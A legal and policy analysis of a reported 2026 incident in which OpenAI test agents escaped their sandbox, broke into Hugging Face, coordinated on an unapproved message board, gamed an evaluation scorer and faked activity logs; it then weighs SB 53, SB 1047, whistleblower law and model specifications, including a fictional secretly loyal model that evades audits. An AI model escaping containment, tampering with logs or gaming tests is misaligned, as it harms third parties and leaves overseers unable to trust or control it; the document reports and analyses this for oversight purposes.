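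The agents were supposed to stay in isolated environments without internet access. They found a way out, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to ExploitGym, and broke into its servers. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described them as going to extreme lengths for a narrow testing goal. An outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, later qualified this account. The agents were still trying to cheat, but they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

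Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the models the public downloads. The company counted more than 17,000 recorded events, rebuilt the affected machines and told the police. It didn't know whose model had attacked it, which the public learned five days later when OpenAI disclosed its part.

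The scale of the incident became clear only in late August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) put the number of agents at about 1,200. They worked in separate environments but communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to the news site Mission Local. Defense One (2026) reported that METR's Ajeya Cotra, who co-led the investigation, called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases of misbehaving agents.

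### No injury, so only deception is left

OpenAI lost control of its agents in the everyday sense, but the law did not require it to report a loss of control because nobody was hurt. The July 2025 draft of SB 53, which also covered financial loss or property damage, probably would have required a report, because Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists.

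The intrusion also resembles two items on the statutory list of catastrophic risks, because the agents carried out a cyberattack with no human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the damage was far below the billion-dollar threshold. The category for stolen or altered model weights doesn't cover the intrusion either, since it also requires an injury.

Arnold and Llerena therefore turned to the remaining category, deception of the developer. They examined each of its conditions: whether the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring, whether the evaluation was designed to elicit such deception, and whether catastrophic risk had materially increased.

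In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the agents might have deceived OpenAI, since the agents had bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But they also wrote that the agents might only have been using every available means to solve the problem. OpenAI's public account did not make clear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

The August findings make it much harder to believe that the agents were only trying to get the answer, since that would not require falsifying the record of how they got it. According to Greenblatt, the agents developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days working out how to trick the scorer into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs as part of that effort. Mission Local reports that they faked parts of their own activity logs.

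OpenAI could still argue that the scorer was not part of its "controls or monitoring", because a scorer marks answers and doesn't restrain anyone. That argument is fair for the scorer but weaker for activity logs, which a company reads to find out what its agents have done. The statute also doesn't seem to require the deception to succeed.

SB 53's exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI designed this one to elicit hacking, so Arnold and Llerena thought the exception arguably did not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exception when it describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

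When OpenAI told its models to hack, with their safeguards off, it was asking for trickery against the software in the test, not against itself. The argument that it invited trickery against itself would be stronger if the testers had deliberately set unsolvable problems to see whether the agents would cheat. SC Media UK reports that much of the traffic on the message board did concern "impossible" challenges, but OpenAI described the exercise as a measurement of hacking ability, and nothing in its account suggests a test of honesty.

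Arnold and Llerena thought the increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's abilities increase the harm it could do somewhat, and they thought an intrusion with no injuries and little financial damage fell far short of a disaster on the statutory scale. OpenAI could also argue that its products were no more dangerous than before, because it had removed the usual safeguards only for the test and deactivated the prototype afterwards.

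There is also a decent case that the intrusion meets the legal definition. The definition includes risk from developing a model, so it doesn't matter that the prototype had no customers. Skeptics could dismiss most examples of models cheating or escaping before July as artificial, but in this case hundreds of agents got away from their developer and attacked a company that had no part in the test. OpenAI wrote that the incident implied that abilities seen in testing "do apply in real-world settings". The false logs add to the risk, because a developer that can't trust its records will be slower to stop the next attack. A prosecutor would still have to explain how such an attack could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion, perhaps by pointing to a hospital network or a payment system.

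Based on what is now public, the agents probably deceived OpenAI, and the evaluation exception probably doesn't apply. Whether catastrophic risk materially increased could be argued either way. So it is quite possible that OpenAI was required to report the incident to California.

### "Did not meet the threshold"

Two California Assembly committees discussed the intrusion at a hearing on 10 August. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Jonathan Snow of Cal OES whether any reports had come in through the state's portal. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Snow replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53, without answering yes or no.

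Snow didn't explain which condition was missing. Bauer-Kahan then listed the requirements as she understood them: enough computing power, enough money, and either 50 deaths or injuries or a billion dollars in damage. Her list left out deception, the only category that could have applied, and Snow did not correct her. The background paper for the hearing, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also left out deception.

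Cal OES may have considered the deception category in private and decided that the increase in catastrophic risk was too speculative, which would be defensible. But the best public evidence of deception, METR and Redwood's findings about the logs, came out about two weeks after Snow gave his answer. Cal OES was still defending the outcome after the findings were published.

OpenAI's witness at the hearing, John Lindsay, would not classify the event either. He told the committees that loss of control has both technical and legal meanings, and that the answer depends partly on whether humans could contain the model. He offered to return to the question once the company finished its investigation.

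A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is sensible as a general principle, since the state doesn't need a frontier AI report when criminals use a fake email to steal an AI company's payroll records. But Snow had already told legislators that the summer's incidents were different because there was no attacker and no human directed the intrusions. Legislators could write a rule that covers attacks by a developer's own models and excludes crimes like payroll theft.

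Arnold and Llerena reply that the law requires the analysis before the facts have been gathered. Judging how serious an incident is requires knowing how the agents got out, how long the company took to notice, and whether anything similar had happened before. Officials need reports to learn these things, but under SB 53 the company has to answer the hardest of these questions on its own to decide whether it must report at all.

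The Hugging Face case supports them. In July it was still unclear whether the agents had hidden anything, and outsiders answered that question only in late August, after OpenAI gave them access on terms that restricted what they could examine. A short notice in July would at least have given Cal OES a formal reason to ask about the logs, though the office would also have needed the power to insist on an answer. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have such powers. They would also require companies to report unexpected events that reveal advanced capabilities in dangerous fields or a failure of the company's safeguards. They think a much wider definition of an incident would be manageable because a report takes only a few lines.

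Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53, and she was probably right. For example, Snow told the committees that OpenAI had detected similar misbehavior in the weeks before the attack, and the statute doesn't require a report to include such warning signs. Snow added that Cal OES was reviewing the thresholds and had briefed frontier developers on their duties.

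OpenAI also disclosed the events to the European Union's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. On Cal OES's reading, the company did not have to report them in California. Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a law that would force AI companies to disclose such hacks, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* recounts. Later that month, OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53.

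### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

In July, Senator Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 a strong law. He later told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident.

The text of that bill mostly supports him. It would have required developers to report an "AI safety incident" to the attorney general within 72 hours of discovering it. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, one kind of incident was a model autonomously doing something nobody had requested. The intrusion fits this well, because OpenAI asked its agents to solve ExploitGym, not to attack another company. Reporting would not have required an injury or proof that the agents had deceived OpenAI.

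But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Such harm could come from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, though a website for sharing AI models may not qualify as that. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), it could also come from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a human did it. Breaking into a company's servers fits this second description much better.

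As under SB 53, OpenAI could therefore have argued under SB 1047 that an intrusion with little damage did not make mass casualties more likely. The argument would have been weaker there, because the increase in risk had to be demonstrable but did not have to be "material". GPT-5.6 Sol very likely cost enough to train to be covered by the bill, and the prototype may have too. So Wiener is probably right, but his bill would have left OpenAI some grounds for dispute.

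Nathan Calvin of Encode put more weight on SB 1047's other provisions, which he told Mission Local would have let the state begin mandatory audits and require companies to take measures against losses of control. Even a perfect reporting rule would have revealed the Hugging Face attack only after it happened.

### The other break-ins of 2026

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test logs, where it found three cases in which Claude models had got into the systems of real organizations. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing that Claude had not broken out of anything. An outside evaluator had left an internet connection open by mistake, Claude had been told that it had no internet access, and the organizations had names very similar to those of the test's invented targets.

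In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which also covered a fourth case. The company judged the behavior reckless because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to hide the behavior.

If that is correct, none of the four cases can fall under the deception category. Oddly, a model that breaks into a company and falsifies its logs might trigger a report, while one that does the same damage openly would not, unless someone gets hurt. Guru also said one of the models involved was not a frontier model. If she meant the term in its legal sense, the reporting duty would not have applied to that model even if it had injured someone.

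Meta also disclosed a break-in by one of its models. The Next Web reports that neither Anthropic's cases nor Meta's triggered the California law. Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German website in May, according to a Reuters report cited by Mission Local, and the company had not previously disclosed the incident. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

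A wider definition of an incident in SB 53 might not have helped Australia much. Neither state's AI law requires a company to tell the victim, and SB 53 doesn't list foreign governments among the parties Cal OES may share reports with. But SB 53's 15-day deadline is much shorter than the months Australia waited, and a Cal OES official who read about a breached health portal would presumably have asked whether the portal's owner knew.

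Snow acknowledged that the incidents he described at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta became known through voluntary disclosure, not a legal duty. Nobody outside the companies can therefore say how many others have occurred. Anthropic found its first three only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look.

### What the attorneys general are investigating

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating OpenAI over the breach. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report, quotes him as saying he has been "engaged with this incident since the start". He said he was watching whether the wider AI industry complies with state law on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. That list does not include SB 53, which Bonta enforces.

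Bonta may have another basis for action. He was one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, and in return the company signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. If OpenAI neglected those commitments, Bonta would not have to show that anyone was injured or that an agent deceived its developer. He could also still bring a case under SB 53 for failure to report, and Snow's remark at a hearing would probably not bind a court.

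Other states have also relied on general law. In *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), the Iowa Attorney General's Office announced on 3 August that 15 states were demanding transparency from OpenAI. The coalition told the company to stop the kind of testing that had led to the hack. Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena. Alabama is investigating whether OpenAI's failure to keep its products safe violated the state's consumer protection law, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The subpoena lets Alabama demand far more than the four items in a California incident report.

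## Protection for employees who report dangers

An attorney general needs to know what to ask about before sending a useful subpoena, and often only an employee of the company can tell the state. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million of his vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The law offered him little help, but OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

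In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. The company makes no agreement that forbids criticism of it over risks, and does not punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
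2. It gives current and former employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organization that has the right expertise.
3. It supports a culture of open criticism, in which employees may also raise concerns in public if they protect trade secrets.
4. It does not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

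### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 added whistleblower rules to California's Labor Code. They protect **covered employees**, defined in FindLaw's copy of the code as those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for making a protected report, or adopt any policy or contract that prevents such a report.

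The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the information shows either that a catastrophic risk from the company's work puts the public in "specific and substantial danger" or that the company has violated SB 53's disclosure rules. An employee who meets this standard is protected even if the belief turns out to be wrong.

A protected report may go to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee authorized to investigate or correct the problem. Cal OES is not on this list, although companies send their incident reports there. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that "federal authority" is undefined and may not include members of Congress.

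An older and more general law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in any industry who report a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or a supervisor. SB 53 made this section much more useful at AI companies by creating new legal duties whose violation employees can report. If a company misses the deadline for an incident report, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or ignores its own framework, any employee may report it to a state agency, including Cal OES. LawAI regards this as SB 53's major success.

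Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The developer must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and response. It must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director whom the employee has accused.

The channel may not fully protect an employee's anonymity. If only a few dozen people are allowed to use it, a manager can often guess who wrote a technical complaint, and LawAI notes that the law doesn't expressly forbid the company from finding out. The law also doesn't specify who should run the channel, so a company could give the job to its own lawyers. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel but needs reasonable cause to win a retaliation case. Someone who reports an honest but poorly founded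 suspicion could therefore be identified and fired without having a claim under SB 53.

### What happens in court

The best part of SB 53 for employees is its rule on proof. Suppose a safety researcher tells her manager in March that the company skipped a test its framework requires, and the company dismisses her in April for poor work. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the much higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Critical reviews from the previous year would help the company much more than reviews her manager wrote in April.

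She could also ask for an injunction before the trial. Under section 1107.1, in FindLaw's copy, the court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the rules. In deciding, it must consider whether the dismissal would deter other covered employees from using their rights. The company might have to take her back while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her lawyers.

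LawAI puts the government's penalty at up to $10,000 per violation, which is at most 0.002% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat, but the employee must be willing to sue.

### The letter's principles against the law

SB 53 only partly meets the first principle. It bans contracts that stop a covered employee from making a protected report, so an agreement like the one OpenAI offered Kokotajlo could not bar such an employee from making that report to the attorney general. The agreement could still forbid a critical blog post. The law's definition of a covered employee also doesn't mention former employees, and Kokotajlo had already left OpenAI when his equity was at stake.

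On the second principle, the internal channel reaches the board, though a director may read about an urgent danger three months late. Employees can also go to regulators, but LawAI points out that the law doesn't guarantee them anonymity or confidentiality. The law provides no channel to independent experts.

A statute can't do much to create the culture of open criticism that the third principle calls for. SB 53 requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights, either through workplace notices or in writing once a year, but it doesn't protect public criticism. It also offers nothing on the fourth principle, and LawAI notes that it does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent.

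In TIME, Ball and Kokotajlo recommended the whistleblower section of SB 1047 as a starting point. That section was also weaker than the letter, because it protected reports to officials but not to the public. But it covered many more people than SB 53 does. It protected all employees, and used almost the same words as SB 53 about assessing, managing and addressing risk to add contractors and unpaid advisers. SB 53 uses those words to determine which employees it protects.

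California's legislature narrowed SB 53's whistleblower protections in stages. An earlier draft protected any employee who reported a critical risk, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The September 2025 amendments removed protection for contractors, according to a separate analysis by the State Assembly.

### New York's older law

The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower provision, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* confirms. The original bill had one that would have made companies post notices of employees' rights and let whistleblowers ask a court for an injunction, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. Legislators removed it in an amendment well before the governor's negotiations, MultiState reports.

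Employees in New York still have some protection, because the RAISE Act leaves their rights under other laws intact. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law forbids employers to retaliate against someone who discloses a practice that the person reasonably believes is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It applies whether or not the matter is part of the person's job. Once the RAISE Act is in force, Section 740 will also protect employees who report breaches of it.

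| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 | New York's section 740 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report a danger that breaks no law | All employees; contractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risk | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees and individual contractors |
| How bad the danger must be | An unreasonable risk of mass casualties or a comparable disaster | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
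| Officials who may receive the report | Attorney general, labor commissioner | Attorney general, federal authorities | Any public body, including legislators |
| Anonymous internal channel | Required | Required of large developers | Not required |

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, but New York still gives most people at an AI company better protection for reporting a danger than California does. LawAI notes that New York's general whistleblower law covers reports of serious harm to even a single person.

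The New York statute requires an employee to try to tell the employer before going to a public body, unless there is an imminent and serious danger or another exception applies. SB 53, by contrast, lets a covered employee go straight to the attorney general. The New York statute is also little use to someone who works in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

### Four hard cases

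A company hires a biologist as a contractor for eight weeks to test whether an unreleased model can help make a weapon. She finds that it can, learns that the company plans to release it anyway, and tells the attorney general. The company ends her contract. SB 53 gives her no claim. LawAI suggests that a contractor who had worked full-time for the company for years could argue in court that she was an employee, but that would be difficult after eight weeks. This is a serious gap because AI companies often use contractors for this kind of testing. Staff of outside evaluation firms have the same problem, since the frontier developer is not their employer. In New York, section 740 would probably protect the biologist.

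A server engineer outside the safety team might notice copies of a model running on machines where no one has put them. Whether he is a covered employee depends on how a court reads the word "responsible". LawAI thinks the word could include anyone who works on information security, or only the few people who handle catastrophic risk.

The Labor Code's definition of a critical safety incident is wider than the one for company reports. It also includes theft of model weights when the only harm is a loss of property. An engineer who protects the weights can therefore say that he addresses the risk of such an incident.

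An employee's safest course is to look for a violation. If the company promised in its framework to monitor internal models and nobody is monitoring them, section 1102.5 protects the employee whatever their job is. This works less well at a smaller frontier developer, which doesn't have to publish a framework and so has fewer promises to break. It is also odd to make a worried engineer study their employer's framework before reporting a danger to the state.

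SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger even if their company has done nothing illegal, provided they have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific, substantial and catastrophic in the legal sense. It could protect, for example, a safety researcher who believes that an unreleased model could shut down a hospital network and that her company guards it too loosely. The legal definition of "catastrophic" is demanding. It excludes a risk of 49 deaths and, as LawAI points out, a risk of several hundred deaths if they would happen in separate incidents.

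Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face intrusion and warned the government. Nobody was hurt in it, so under SB 53 the employee would have to explain how a similar escape could have caused a disaster. A careful researcher could probably do this, but might reasonably hesitate to risk their career on it.

Many complaints are about dangers too small to be catastrophic risks under SB 53. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. A former xAI engineer claims in a California lawsuit that the company fired him for warning about safety, bias and other risks in its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. SB 53's definition of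 catastrophic risk doesn't include bias or ordinary harm to children, so employees with such concerns usually need to point to a violation of some other law.

Suppose a covered employee reports a serious danger to the attorney general, hears nothing for two months, and then tells a newspaper reporter. SB 53 protects only the first report. New York's section 740 wouldn't protect the second either, since a newspaper is not a public body. If the company then fires the employee, it will blame the newspaper story, and the employee will have to show that the earlier report contributed to the firing. The fourth Right to Warn principle covers this situation. It makes sense to require employees to try officials first, because a newspaper can't easily judge which technical details would help an attacker. But there is much less reason to leave employees unprotected when officials do nothing, especially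 since SB 53 gives the attorney general no deadline to reply.

### Is the protection an illusion?

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized the late amendments to SB 53 for narrowing who qualifies and weakening the safeguards that critics wanted. The criticism is fair for contractors and most engineers. Someone who has heard that California protects AI whistleblowers could easily report a danger and lose their job before learning that the law doesn't cover them.

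The bill's three sponsors, Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, still backed it after the amendments. Their support is defensible. Before SB 53, a safety researcher in California who reported a lawful but catastrophic danger had no specific protection, and companies' safety promises were mostly voluntary, so breaking one was rarely a violation that anyone could report. LawAI judges the whistleblower provisions a partial success and thinks they likely cover most employees whose work relates to AI safety. The employees with the best evidence of a catastrophic danger therefore gained a real right, with a rule on proof that companies will find hard to satisfy. "Illusion" is too strong a word for their protection, but it does describe what the law offers everyone else.

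### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reasons for the dismissals.

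Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations. He denied ever sharing its intellectual property. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI instead objected that Wang had accessed an executive's email. Wang replied that the access had once been necessary for work and that the IT department had failed to remove it on request.

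All three called OpenAI's reasons for firing them pretexts. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside evaluators in, and warned that the dismissals were discouraging colleagues from speaking openly. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter. METR declined to comment.

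SB 53 might not apply even if the researchers are right about OpenAI's motives. Korbak and Balesni very likely count as covered employees, because they investigated agents that had evaded and probably deceived their developer. Wang may count too, depending on the job's duties. But METR is a private nonprofit, not the attorney general, a federal authority or anyone's supervisor, so telling METR about a danger is not a protected report, however grave the danger. A claim based only on conversations with METR would probably fail.

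The claim would be much stronger if the researchers had also warned their managers, though the court would consider what they said and when. A general plea for more outside testing is unlikely to qualify for protection, since it needn't allege a specific danger or a violation. A message that OpenAI was ignoring a safeguard promised in its framework would probably qualify. Neither side's public account, as NPR and Chan reported it, describes such a warning.

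If there was such a warning, the outcome would depend on whether the warning contributed to the dismissals and whether OpenAI could prove that it would have fired the researchers anyway. The company would need clear evidence of the policy violations, and evidence that it had dismissed other people for similar ones would help. OpenAI put nothing in writing for Korbak at the time, which would not help its defense. Wang's case might end differently from the other two, because reading an executive's email is easier to separate from a safety complaint than talking to a safety evaluator is.

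The researchers might also have a claim under section 1102.5 if they reported a violation of another law. In November 2026 Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and nuisance, and alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before. An employee who had told a manager about such signs would have a decent argument that they had reasonable cause to suspect a violation.

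The dispute shows why it matters who employees are permitted to report to. METR is the kind of independent expert body that the Right to Warn letter called for employees to be able to reach, and it helped establish what the agents had done. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what leaves the company, because outside evaluators see valuable secrets. Lawmakers could respect that interest by protecting disclosures to approved evaluators bound by confidentiality.

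### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees anywhere in the country who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger breaks no law. The bill has no threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage, so the employee who foresaw the Hugging Face intrusion would have a much easier case. It would also bar companies from using agreements signed in advance to force such disputes into private arbitration.

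In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical version of Grassley's original bill as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The amendment also covers contractors. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act includes whistleblower protections too. All three were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote on 20 August 2026. They considered Grassley's original bill the strongest and thought the defense bill gave it the best chance of reaching a vote.

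## Why neither law requires a published model specification

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a company to publish a model specification, the document in which it says what it trains its models to do. OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs voluntarily. An employee who suspects that a company is secretly training its models to serve one executive has a stronger case if the company has published its specification.

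### What a specification contains

A company starts by writing down how it wants a model to behave. As the AI Futures Project explains in its post on public prompts, people and AI systems then turn that document into thousands of questions with good and bad answers, and the company trains the model on them, often for weeks or months. If the training works, the model behaves as the document describes.

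OpenAI's version, the Model Spec, is built around a "chain of command", which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers who build products on the model, and users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules from defaults. No user or developer can override the rule against helping to make a bomb, but a user who asks for a comic insult should generally get one, because the rule against abuse is a default.

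People easily confuse specifications with system prompts, usage policies and safety frameworks. The table shows what each might contain about bombs.

| Document | What it governs | Possible content | Do the two laws require publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model specification | How a model should behave | The model discusses the history of the Manhattan Project but refuses to help build a bomb | No |
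| System prompt | How a model should behave in one product | In a chemistry tutor for children, the model avoids the subject of explosives | No |
| Usage policy | What customers may do with a model | Customers may not use the model to develop weapons | Only general restrictions on use |
| Safety framework | How the company handles severe risks | The company tests whether the model could help a novice build a nuclear weapon, and adds safeguards if it could | Yes, for large frontier developers |

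### What comes closest in the statutes

The transparency report must give a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A company could write that the model is for coding, research and general assistance, and that customers may not use it for fraud or weapons. That would satisfy both laws, but a reader wouldn't know whether the model will criticize the company that made it, or whose orders it follows when two people disagree.

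A large developer could mention its specification in its safety framework, as one of its precautions against catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to. The ban on false statements covers only catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, so a company that falsely denied training its chatbot to praise its owner would probably not violate the ban, though it might violate other laws.

The findings in AGORA's copy of California's SB 53 don't mention model specifications, so the reason for leaving them out has to be inferred. The law's safety framework requirement mostly made an existing practice compulsory, but published specifications were less common. In 2025 the AI Futures Project knew of only two companies that had more or less published theirs. Much of a specification also concerns tone, politics and everyday honesty, which have little to do with mass casualties.

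That is a decent reason for a law about catastrophic risk not to require the whole specification, but it applies poorly to the parts about whose orders a model obeys and whether it accepts oversight, because those bear directly on loss of control. New York's office could perhaps require publication of these parts by rule, under its power to consider further publication requirements.

### Why outsiders would want to read it

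In 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and brown Vikings, Founding Fathers and Nazi soldiers. According to the AI Futures Project, this happened because the prompt told the model to add different genders and ethnicities when the user hadn't specified any, and not to reveal that instruction. Users who saw the odd pictures couldn't tell whether Google had intended them.

With a published specification, users can often tell whether a model's behavior is a fault. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and OpenAI counts a lecture on the ethics of tobacco as a violation, so a user who gets one knows it is a fault. Ball and Kokotajlo wrote in TIME that they hoped researchers would collect such faults and use them to study how training goes wrong.

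They also expected outsiders to find mistakes in the specifications themselves. OpenAI reports that public feedback has led to many changes since it published the first version of its specification in 2024.

Their third reason was that people have a right to know which principles powerful AI systems follow. A citizen who applies for a disability benefit can look up the rules that the official must follow. If a model takes over the official's job, the citizen has just as much reason to see the principles behind its decisions.

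The AI Futures Project also worried about models' influence on opinion. Like a search engine, a chatbot can make an idea hard to find, but it can also argue people out of it. The group imagined a sad user asking ChatGPT for comfort and getting a recommendation for a particular brand of antidepressant. OpenAI has since stated in its Model Spec that it intends to optimize the model's answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. Because this commitment is public, journalists can ask whether OpenAI is keeping it.

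### A model that serves one person

Another reason the AI 2027 authors want a published specification is that someone inside a company could make its models secretly loyal to themselves. This reason matters more as models become more powerful. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025), written for the AI Futures Project, tells such a story about OpenBrain, the fictional company in AI 2027.

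By July 2027, AI does most of OpenBrain's research. The chief executive has private access to a model that never refuses a request and whose conversations nobody logs. In August he orders it to corrupt the training of the company's other models. To get it the access it needs, he tells a few submissive employees that he is investigating spies. The next model appears to follow OpenBrain's specification but is loyal to him, and it passes this loyalty on to its successor. The government then sets up an oversight committee, which believes it is in control. Rival companies test the model for hidden loyalties and find none, because the model recognizes their tests. By the end, the president is a figurehead for the chief executive.

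The story assumes that companies learn to give models the goals they choose, but that checking those goals remains hard. It also assumes that one company has a clear lead and a chief executive who wants to rule. The AI Futures Project's members put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at 2% to 20%, if AI itself does not take over first. These are guesses, but even 2% is high for such an event.

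A published specification would not have stopped this plot, because the specification was sincere and the chief executive went around it. Publication would help more against another method that Kastner describes in a note. There, the chief executive edits the internal specification to resolve conflicts between instructions in his favor, and gives the public a summary that leaves this out. If the law required the full text, he would have to publish the incriminating clause or get his staff to help hide it, which would add possible whistleblowers.

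Someone planning a coup might not need to hide anything. Kastner thinks current model specifications are vague about how to resolve conflicts, and a company could leave unclear who has the final say. The AI Futures Project therefore wants specifications to be public and people to check them for anything that would let someone stage a coup.

Simple versions of secret loyalty already exist. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper from a 2026 machine learning conference, reports that researchers can train them into openly available models without auditors noticing, if the auditors see only the models' answers. The paper also mentions a commercial model that consulted one individual's views before answering some political questions.

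Grok 4 did something similar in July 2025. When users asked for its opinion, it looked up what xAI or Elon Musk had said in order to align itself with the company, according to an xAI explanation recorded by the programmer Simon Willison. xAI said the model had reasoned its way to this and was not following an instruction. If so, nobody could have found the behavior by reading a specification, but a specification that required independence would have made it clearly a fault.

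### A public specification and a secret one

Suppose a large frontier developer publishes a specification in January 2027 that requires its models to tell the truth, obey the law and accept oversight from safety staff. In March, the company starts using an unreleased model internally for research, legal work and security. It gives this model an extra page of instructions to follow the chief executive when the chief executive's orders conflict with company procedure, and to keep the exchange out of the logs.

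No transparency report is due, because the company hasn't deployed the model. The state receives a summary of the risk only if somebody assessed that risk, and the safety staff may not know that the extra page exists. The company's framework offers the best chance of catching the page. If the company promised in the framework to log all internal use, the page breaks that promise, and any employee in California who finds the page can report a violation.

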